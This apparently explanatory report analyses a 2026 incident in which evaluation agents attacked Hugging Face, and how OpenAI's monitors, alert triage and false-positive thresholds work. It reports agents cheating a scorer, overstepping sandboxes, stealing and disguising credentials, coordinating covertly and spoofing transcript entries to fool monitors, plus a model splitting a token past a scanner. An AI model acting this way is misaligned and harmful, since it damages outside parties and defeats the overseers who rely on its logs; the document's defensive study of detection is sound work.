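The agents' actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday, but Hugging Face's response was not the main reason. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and that the attack had produced little of use to the agents. Other agents carried on and copied source code in the early hours of Monday.

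### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

After cutting off the agents, Hugging Face had to find out what they had done. In its first disclosure, the company mentioned a log of more than 17,000 events. The later timeline covers about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

More than a quarter of these actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's internal systems. Many of the early ones ran on another company's machine, which the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face's sensors could not have recorded these commands, so its detectors never had the full sequence during the attack, and the company must have recovered the evidence afterwards.

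Hugging Face gave the log to its own analysis agents. They put the events in order, listed addresses and other traces to search for, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Before sending stolen data out, the agents compressed it, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces. Security teams often look for stolen secrets by searching logs for recognisable text, such as the characters that begin a certain type of access key. Compression and scrambling change those characters, and splitting can put half of a password in one log entry and half in another. A plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found four times as many after it reproduced the scrambling key and reversed the process.

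If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the plain search, it would have missed three-quarters of the secrets it later recovered, though it had already begun replacing others as a precaution. According to Elastic, the company's responders also reported that the agents had carelessly left encryption keys behind, which may be why the decoding was possible. A more careful intruder could have left Hugging Face with logs full of unreadable text.

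### Why hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models hosted by their developers. This meant sending large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safety filters blocked. In the company's view, these filters cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

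A filter that reads only the request can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. Someone cleaning up after a break-in might reasonably ask it to "decode this program and explain what it does", but so might an attacker who wants to reuse another attacker's tools. Anthropic's verification programme for security testers is one way to give the filter more information, but it would help a company in this position only if somebody had enrolled before the incident.

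Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model in advance, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

The company has not measured how accurate the reconstruction is, and there is reason for caution. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse OpenAI's records, the agents made errors and poor judgements that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The evidence may also be misleading, because attacking agents unintentionally fabricate large amounts of it, according to a post-mortem that SANS describes. The post-mortem advises victims to rebuild their machines from clean copies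 instead of relying on a reconstructed path that may never have happened.

Other records do support the main outline. Hugging Face's count of actions and Wijk and colleagues' count of messages both peak on 11 July, although they come from different data. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories, so outsiders can examine some of the evidence.

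### Which ordinary rules applied

The agents found previously unknown flaws, but much of what they did next was familiar. Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already sold. Many of the later stages took place in Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines. The harmless causes in this table are plausible examples that did not come from Elastic.

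| Stage | Elastic's rule | Harmless activity that might trigger it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worker starts a program it does not normally start | Suspicious Web Server Child Process | A worker that uses a command-line tool to convert files |
| A worker's account reads stored secrets | Kubernetes Secret get or list from Node or Pod Service Account | A program that fetches its own password when it starts |
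| Someone creates a container with control over its host machine | Kubernetes Privileged Pod Created | The installation of a security sensor |
| A copied cloud credential checks which account it belongs to | AWS STS GetCallerIdentity API Called for the First Time | A new maintenance script |

Elastic recommends monitoring such outcomes even when a trusted agent or worker causes them, because an attacker who takes over the worker also acts under its name. Rules about routine steps, such as installing packages, are noisier, and Elastic advises adjusting them to each machine's purpose.

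The mapping shows that suitable rules existed, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught the attack in time. Elastic profits if readers buy the rules. It gives no false-positive rate and says it does not claim complete coverage. Elastic also replayed the intrusion, using mock data based on public reports, through another of its products, which uses language models to join alerts into chains. A test on mock data leaves out the thousands of ordinary alerts that Hugging Face's systems would have produced that weekend.

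A rule that alerts on unexpected programs would also have missed the first theft. At 04:38 on 11 July, a worker opened a malicious dataset and returned some of its configuration, including credentials, without starting any new program. Within half an hour the credentials were on the agents' message board. The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07, so the rule could not have raised an alert until then, about eleven and a half hours after the theft.

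The agents' control traffic was also hard to distinguish from normal traffic. The agents sent instructions to the captured workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which the workers had good reason to contact, so rules that flag destinations with a bad reputation would not have fired. The timing was more unusual, because each captured worker checked for instructions every five seconds. But ordinary health checks are just as regular, so to tell the two apart, an analyst would have needed to know which requests a worker normally repeats.

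Elastic also lists signs that Hugging Face's responders used to recognise an agent. The intruders repeated commands that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed ones and used terms from the benchmark in their searches. A careless person can make the same mistakes, and Elastic suggests using these signs only as context for other alerts. The benchmark terms were the most informative because they pointed to the intruders' goal.

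### What the outside investigation could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators state that they disclosed every removal important to their conclusions. They confirmed that agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory on 26 June. The transcript of the first agent to gain them also shows it discovering a message board, so there was a board for the responders to find the next day.

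The investigators could not check how OpenAI handled its alerts, because the agreement excluded both OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI's report is the only source for what the on-call staff concluded and for the leaders' lack of awareness. Much of that account is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but the company chose which signals to include. OpenAI reported no alerts between 8 and 19 July, which may mean that no tool raised one or that OpenAI did not consider them worth mentioning.

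The investigators and the companies describe the agents' motive differently. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's timeline describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation by an agent that thought Hugging Face might host reference solutions. OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat but found that most already knew how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that cheating would look legitimate. A decoy file labelled as an answer key might therefore have attracted fewer of these agents than one that seemed to describe the scorer.

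The most worrying finding for monitoring is that the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one tool call while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. In one case the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' setup steps remained visible, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more careful ones.

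OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors read a different log. A detector like TraceAegis, which judges an agent by its recorded tool calls, would be vulnerable to such tampering if the agent could reach the system that records them. A record of program starts made from outside the sandbox would show the command that actually ran, which is a strong reason to keep one even when the agent's own log looks complete.

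### Failures of detection, triage and authority

The clearest detection failure was at OpenAI between 8 and 19 July, when, by the company's account, hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without setting off an alarm. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to agents' reasoning, and claims this would have warned its security team more than a day before the breach. At Hugging Face, the sensors did produce signals, but triage failed because their severity stayed too low.

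The handling of the 27 June alert was also a triage failure. The tool worked, and the responders found the right evaluation and even the message board, but they treated an authorised test as an explanation for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but does not specify which.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June probably would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI took the much more drastic step of taking the whole server offline on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server started. A stop would have helped only if OpenAI had also asked why agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages, and had kept the research model away from shared services until it knew. To do that, someone would have had to connect what the internal team saw in May, what the responders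 found in June and what came to light during the outage in July. Hugging Face also needed someone to connect its alerts, which came over a single weekend.

The authority to stop an evaluation mattered more on 19 July. OpenAI does not say whether its on-call staff could stop one themselves, or how much of the five and a half hours they spent investigating. It plans to introduce clearer rules about who may pause activity or isolate systems, and a tool for halting every evaluation of one type at once. Both changes suggest that stopping the evaluation took longer than necessary. The agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so responders might have prevented that theft if they had been able to halt the evaluation within an hour or two.

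The post-mortem that SANS describes recommends giving each agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down. A shutdown is easier to accept for an evaluation than for an agent that serves customers. If OpenAI stops a test because of a false alarm, it loses some computing time and has to rerun the test.

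## OpenAI's monitors for its own agents

When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's reasoning. They covered most of the work of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the ExploitGym evaluations involved in the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the monitors to such evaluations and set rules for how staff should respond to alerts.

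The technique is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Separate software checks the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works, and its tool calls for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says its monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things.

### Judging an action against the task

OpenAI's monitors are meant to assess whether an action is acceptable given the agent's task, while a baseline shows whether the action is rare for the account. Suppose a coding agent assigned to fix a broken test opens another team's password file. If agents on that account open such files every week, a baseline will treat the action as normal, but a monitor that is given the task can flag it every time. The monitor also needs no history, so it can assess an agent on its first run.

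OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A detector with a simple baseline of message counts would have missed this rise.

An agent's reasoning can also distinguish it from others whose actions look the same. Some agents read the message board in July, decided that the others were doing something unethical and left. Others had doubts but joined in, including one that wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized". In a log of visits to the board, both groups would look the same at first. Security staff would want to know about the board in either case, but it would be more urgent to stop the agents that joined in.

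This method depends on knowing the task's limits. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the ExploitGym agents. Outsiders therefore can't check how clearly the prompt ruled out attacks on other systems, or how easy the decision would have been for a monitor.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

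OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model, then paused that access after the model broke rules in ways that earlier tests had not covered.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public contest it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub.

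In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Storing half a token and joining two pieces of text are ordinary programming steps, so the model's actions revealed the workaround only when viewed in sequence. However, the model also said, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it wanted to get around the scanner.

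OpenAI's new monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. Users are well placed to judge whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, because they know what they asked for.

OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the rerun was not an exact comparison.

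Some of the misses look more serious than the label suggests:

- The model started a second coding agent with a setting that relaxes its safety controls, though it didn't need to.
- It logged in to other machines belonging to its user, and tried to log in to machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason.
- It issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

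The third miss would have done damage if the command had worked. The second resembles the movement between systems that Anthropic found to be the strongest marker of high risk among banned accounts. Simpler detectors might have caught some of this behaviour. Sysdig already had a rule to detect agents started with their safety controls turned off, and a baseline of which machines each employee's account uses could have flagged the attempted logins.

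OpenAI says it made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The monitor evidently raised false alarms, but OpenAI does not say how many.

### How the August monitor works

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger system that works in stages. In the first stage, small detectors called activation classifiers examine the numbers a model computes internally for every word or part of a word it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Each further stage is more sophisticated and uses more computing power.

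These invented figures show why stages help. Suppose OpenAI monitors a million runs, 100 of which involve misconduct. The classifiers flag 95% of the bad runs and 2% of the harmless ones. A first investigator keeps 90% of the flagged bad runs and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. A second investigator keeps 90% of the remaining bad runs and 5% of the remaining harmless ones.

| After this stage | Bad runs still flagged | Harmless runs still flagged | Precision |
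| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation classifiers | 95 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| First investigator | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |
| Second investigator | about 77 | about 10 | 89% |

The classifiers use little enough compute to check every run, and the investigators, which use more, read only about 2% of the runs. But no later stage can recover the five bad runs that the classifiers missed. The stages may also make the same mistakes. For example, all three could flag legitimate security tests as attacks, and then far more than 10 harmless runs would remain.

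Because the classifiers run so often, they need a low error rate. If a classifier had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each check, and the errors were independent, a run with 100,000 checks would still have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Precision would also fall if the models behaved better. In an ExploitGym test after the attack, OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the bad runs in the example fell from 100 to 1, the same monitor would still raise about 10 false alerts, and only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

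OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the more capable model that followed, OpenAI requires it for all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies widely between workloads.

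### Who must stop the agent, and when

The monitors send alerts to security and research staff. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. This target does not cover the time before the activity is flagged, so OpenAI could meet it even if an agent had been working for hours by then.

If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the paged staff may also end the experiment. It is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

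The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. After the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. If the new rule had applied, the deadline for a pause would have been 12:33 UTC, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

It is less certain that the rule would have helped with the port sweep on 27 June. Responders traced that alert to an authorised evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they might have reached the same conclusion within 30 minutes and called the alert a false positive. To prevent this, OpenAI has to count an alert as a false positive only if the activity was within the agent's task, not merely because its source is known. OpenAI is developing severity levels that specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised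 coordination between agents, which would cover the message board.

### Logs, sensors and decoys

OpenAI is also expanding the ordinary security monitoring of its research systems. Part of this is what it calls a "common monitoring baseline", meaning a minimum set of records that every research environment must collect, not a statistical description of normal behaviour. These records cover identities and permissions, network traffic, and changes to the systems that manage the computers.

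OpenAI is adding sensors to individual machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain more privileges. These sensors can record actions that do not appear in an agent's tool calls. In June, for example, agents installed plugins on Artifactory that could run commands on the server. Monitoring the agents could have shown them installing a plugin and sending it instructions, but a sensor on the server would have recorded what the plugin did.

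OpenAI is also planting tripwires, which are decoys that a legitimate task gives an agent no reason to touch. In a test described in its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of the tests. Tripwires in their place would have exposed those runs.

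Astra did not touch the decoys in these tests. That may reflect better behaviour, but an agent that avoids a decoy can still misbehave elsewhere. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and the same limitation applies to decoys that are never touched.

Finally, automated programs will regularly test whether the controls still work. Without these tests, a broken sensor could be mistaken for a quiet network, since neither produces alerts.

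### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI's publications from July to September describe several tests and reviews that used its monitors.

| What OpenAI examined | Number of runs | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past training and evaluation runs, after the July attack | millions | Cheating and probing of the environment increased in training runs behind the research model |
| Tasks on which the long-running model had misbehaved | "a small set" | New safeguards caught considerably more misconduct |
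| Runs from the July attack, read by the auto-review model | not stated | It would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Simulated internal coding tasks | more than 54,000 | Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol |

The reported results include neither the number of alerts by severity nor the share of harmless runs that a monitor flagged by mistake. The simulation comes closest to a test on ordinary work, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives only the ratio of flags between the two models, which doesn't show how much misconduct fell. Suppose Sol received 540 flags and Astra 270. If all of them were correct, misconduct fell by half. If 200 of each model's flags were false, real cases fell from 340 to 70, about 80%. OpenAI also reports that monitoring based on written reasoning is less reliable for Astra than for Sol, so part of the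 difference could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misconduct.

### Would OpenAI have known a day earlier?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It does not say which activity would have triggered the page. The table lists some candidates from OpenAI's timeline and gives the time between each one and 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face worker first exposed internal data.

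| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Time before the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet | about 77 hours |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Started the new message board | about 61 hours |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online | about 44 hours |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Uploaded files to an outside account with leaked credentials | about 34 hours |
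| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens | about 19 hours |

Any of the first four would fit the claim, but they would have led to very different outcomes. A page on the morning of 8 July could have prevented all the later steps. A page 25 hours before the breach could have protected Hugging Face but not every outside party, because by then the agents had entered the application on Modal.

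The claim is plausible because there were so many agents to catch. If 200 agents were misbehaving by 10 July, and a monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each one, it would have had an 87% chance of catching at least one. In practice the agents copied each other's methods, so a monitor that missed one might have missed many. An alert about this attack would not show that the monitor could catch a single agent acting alone.

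Hindsight may also have helped, because while investigating the attack, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. It does not say whether the deployed system in its claim includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI tested the system on the attack that had guided the improvements, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a different kind of attack.

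The larger problem is that a monitor that paged staff about every run would also pass this test. To measure false alarms, OpenAI would need to run the same monitor, with the same settings, on ordinary training and evaluation runs from that week and have people check and count the false alarms. Without that count, nobody outside the company can tell whether staff would have received only this page that night or fifty. Staff who received fifty would have been more likely to dismiss this one, as they dismissed the alert in June.

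### Would automatic review have stopped the attack?

OpenAI's other claim concerns auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex. When a tool call needs extra permissions, another model reviews it first and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July attack. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes the result as "a multitude" of dangerous actions, which could be far fewer than most. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the runs.

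How much protection a reviewer provides by flagging "most" dangerous actions depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a run contains 10 dangerous actions, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. If the first flag pauses the whole run, the system will almost certainly stop the agent before it finishes. If each flag blocks only one action, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets through. The research model was persistent, and the long-running model had responded to a blocked token by disguising it, so blocking single actions might only have delayed the attack.

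A review of recorded runs can't settle this, because the agents in the recordings never received a refusal. OpenAI did test Astra in simulated office tasks that began just after auto-review had refused an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. This is encouraging for Astra, but it doesn't show what the July agents would have done.

Auto-review may also have missed some early steps. The agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any weakness. If writing a file to Artifactory needed no extra permission, the reviewer would not have examined the write.

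False positives matter here for a different reason than they do in alerts that page security staff. As with AgentBouncer, a small error rate per tool call could needlessly interrupt many sessions, and developers who are interrupted often may start approving requests without reading them.

OpenAI also points out that the safety classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is true but not very informative about detection, because ExploitGym asks agents to write attacks, and the classifiers would flag an agent doing the task as intended. OpenAI had turned them off for that reason. Leaving them on might have prevented the July attack, but only by preventing the evaluation as well.

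### The same monitoring for customers

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all customer use of the model with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex may then prompt the user to review the action before the work continues. For programs that connect to Astra directly, the task stops.

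OpenAI warns that the system may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Long tasks give a monitor more chances to make a mistake, and wrongly stopping one can waste more work.

Users' decisions could supply some of the missing evidence. If users reviewed 1,000 paused tasks and allowed 900 to continue, OpenAI would have a first estimate that about 10% of the alerts were correct. It would have to check a sample of these decisions, since some users will approve an action without reading it and others will abandon harmless work. The estimate would also not cover misconduct that the monitor missed.

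## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

Reviewing a paused task or an alert takes time even when nothing is wrong. A team can reduce these interruptions by raising its alert threshold, but it will usually miss more attacks. The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks each cause, and on how many alerts the analysts can review.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

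In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked people who work in security operations centres, the teams that receive an organisation's alerts, about the quality of those alerts, surveying 20 people and interviewing 21 from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often reported a security event when there had been none.

The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's impression, not a measurement. The analysts interviewed used "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, the detector has correctly identified the activity it was built to detect, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule that reports outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run them. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

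Both kinds waste an analyst's time, but they need different remedies. An engineer can rewrite a rule that misfires, such as one that raised an alert for a database attack every time a customer sold a "drop table", a piece of furniture that shares its name with a database command. A better detector would not remove benign triggers, because the detector is already right. Most false positives about agents are probably benign triggers, since a baseline shows only that activity is unusual.

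In these cases the analyst needs to know the organisation. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another interviewee had been misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays, which were not working days there.

The study is partly out of date, because only two of its survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, mostly in the British security industry. But *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a later study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, supports the distinction with data. It analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were attacks that failed, and only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks.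 The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so a company's mix could be quite different. The team could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks in that period from the network alerts, so a team can have far too many alerts and still miss attacks.

### Why unusual activity is a poor sign of harm

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained part of this in their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*. They wanted to know why few organisations used the anomaly detectors that researchers kept proposing, even though machine learning had succeeded in so many other fields. One of their answers is that learning methods are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than things that don't.

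An anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity, whereas a spam filter learns from examples of both spam and wanted mail. Treating anything unfamiliar as an attack assumes that the detector's examples cover all normal activity, which is the "closed world" in the title of Sommer and Paxson's paper. Real networks change too much for this assumption to hold. Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap: the detector reports that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. The gap is especially wide for a coding agent that does a different job every day.

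They also argued that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, and a spelling checker or a reader can correct a misread letter in a scanned document. A spam filter's designer can let some spam through to protect wanted mail, because a little spam does little harm. An intrusion detector's designer has no such harmless mistake to favour, because a false positive takes up a skilled person's time and one missed intruder may be enough to endanger the whole network.

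Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and understanding what it can and cannot find. The expectations for Drift's connection, such as "never runs a bulk export", fit this advice. Activity that breaks them would be hard to explain innocently, so the semantic gap is small.

### When an alert is worth opening

Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to open an alert. Let p be the probability that it comes from an attack, which Bayes' rule gives, Cf the cost of a false alarm and Cm the cost of a miss. If she opens the alert, she wastes Cf when the activity is harmless, so the expected waste is (1 − p) × Cf. If she ignores it, the company loses Cm when the activity is an attack, so the expected loss is p × Cm. Opening the alert is cheaper when

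p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf

Adding p × Cf to both sides gives p × (Cf + Cm) > Cf, and therefore

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If a false alarm costs $50, which is half an hour's work at $100 an hour, and a missed attack costs $500,000, the threshold is 50 / 500,050, or about 1 in 10,000. In the opening example, about 0.9% of alerts were genuine, roughly 90 times the threshold, so by this rule the analysts should open all of them.

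The rule assumes that an investigation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because the thief has already copied some of the data, the threshold rises to about 1 in 5,000. The analyst can also reach the wrong conclusion. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed six real cases to 12 analysts at a European security centre. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. An analyst who closes an alert for the wrong reason may write an exception that suppresses the alert for a later attack.

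More seriously, the rule treats each alert as a separate chance to stop an attack. At the supercomputing centre, 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. This equals the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so under the rule, opening every alert should roughly break even. But opening all 115.6 million alerts at $50 each would have cost about $5.8 billion, and could have revealed at most seven attacks, worth $3.5 million at $500,000 each. The calculation fails because one attack can produce more than a thousand alerts, and once an analyst has opened one of them, opening the rest prevents little further loss. Cf and Cm should therefore apply to each group of alerts that may share a cause, not to each alert.

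Some of the centres that Alahmadi and colleagues studied monitor other companies' networks for a fee. Their analysts tended to report anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or paying fines. The customer bears most of the burden of the resulting false alarms, so the provider has a reason to set a lower threshold than the customer would choose.

Finally, Cf can grow with the number of false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue to include the decline in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) says that analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local activity usually causes. This saves time, but an attacker who triggers only those alerts can go unnoticed.

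### What ten analysts can handle

The cost rule assumes that an analyst is free to open each alert. Ten analysts who each close 16 alerts a day can handle 160, but the detector in the opening example raises about 1,009. If the detector still catches 9 of the 10 malicious events, the analysts have time for 151 false alarms among the 999,990 harmless events. The false-positive rate must therefore fall from 0.001 to about 0.00015, which raises precision to 5.6%.

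The alerts that analysts no longer have time to open may still be worth examining. An alert with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a separate attack has an expected loss of $500, ten times the cost of examining it. The company could save money by hiring another analyst, until the expected loss from each remaining alert is less than the cost of examining it.

Ten is a realistic number of staff, since the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) describes a typical security centre as having ten full-time employees, though not all of them handle alerts. Most centres also operate around the clock, so ten people who each work five days a week and close 16 alerts per working day average only about 114 alerts a day over the whole week.

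Sixteen alerts a day per analyst may also be optimistic, because that leaves only 30 minutes for each. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. In Abnormal AI's survey, just over half of organisations needed at least four hours, but that included repairs. The table still assumes ten analysts working eight hours each and a detection rate of 0.9.

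| Time per alert | Alerts the team can close in a day | False-positive rate it can afford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 160 | about 0.00015 |
| 45 minutes | about 107 | about 0.0001 |
| 75 minutes | 64 | about 0.00006 |

Surveys disagree about how many alerts teams receive. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners in North America found an average of 4,330 a day, according to CIO Dive. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that seven employees handle these alerts and investigate 37% of them. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour day, so either software does most of the investigating or many of the investigations are cursory.

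Respondents to Prophet Security's survey received a median of about 100 alerts a day, though a few very large organisations pulled the average close to 1,000. They left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), and 60% of respondents recalled at least one such alert that later became a serious incident, which doesn't show how many of the ignored alerts mattered. Prophet Security and Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey, both sell AI for investigating alerts, so they benefit if analysts seem overwhelmed.

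### Why a stricter threshold misses more attacks

The simplest way to cut the alerts from 1,009 to 160 is to raise the threshold, but this can miss attacks because their scores usually overlap with those of harmless events. For example, a thief who copies a few files may score lower than an employee with an unusual deadline.

Suppose the scores of harmless events and of attacks follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.001 has its threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the harmless average. To reach a false-positive rate of 0.00015, the team must raise the threshold to about 3.6, and detection falls to 78%. If each alert takes 75 minutes to handle, the team must raise it to about 3.9, and detection falls to 69%.

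A stricter threshold misses the attacks that look most like ordinary work. Yang and colleagues found that rare patterns of alerts could help separate real attacks from the rest, which favours ranking alerts by rarity. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) warns that such ranking methods often perform poorly against attackers who use legitimate system commands. Both can be true, since a stricter threshold would miss careful attackers first.

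To keep detection at 0.9, the team needs better evidence about each alert, fewer alerts per attack, or less to lose from a miss.

### Grouping alerts and combining signals

Grouping related alerts can save analysts a lot of work. In one attack at the supercomputing centre, an intruder took over a database server and used it to try to log in to other machines. One type of login attempt alone raised 1,069 alerts. If the system had grouped them by server, an analyst would have had one case containing all the evidence.

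The risk is that an analyst will close a whole group of alerts because of one explanation. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, the alerts came from a scheduled vulnerability scan, which anyone who knew the server's purpose could easily recognise. If an intruder took over that server, the system might group the intruder's activity with the scan. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they accepted an authorised evaluation as the explanation for a port sweep.

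A team can also require several signals before it raises an alert. Analysts in the 2022 interviews had more confidence in alarms that combined different sources, particularly when they had written the rules themselves. But requiring more signals means missing more attacks. If each of three independent signals appears in 70% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, requiring all three would catch about 34% of attacks and flag one in a million harmless events.

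| Signals required | Attacks caught | False alarms per million harmless events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 97% | about 29,700 |
| At least two | 78% | about 300 |
| All three | 34% | about 1 |

Requiring all three signals before raising an alert removes nearly every false alarm but misses two-thirds of attacks. Requiring two still produces more alerts than ten analysts can handle. Real signals are also rarely independent. Requiring several signals works badly against intruders who leave few traces, like the Drift thief, because a missing log may remove one of the signals needed.

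### Using the agent's task as context

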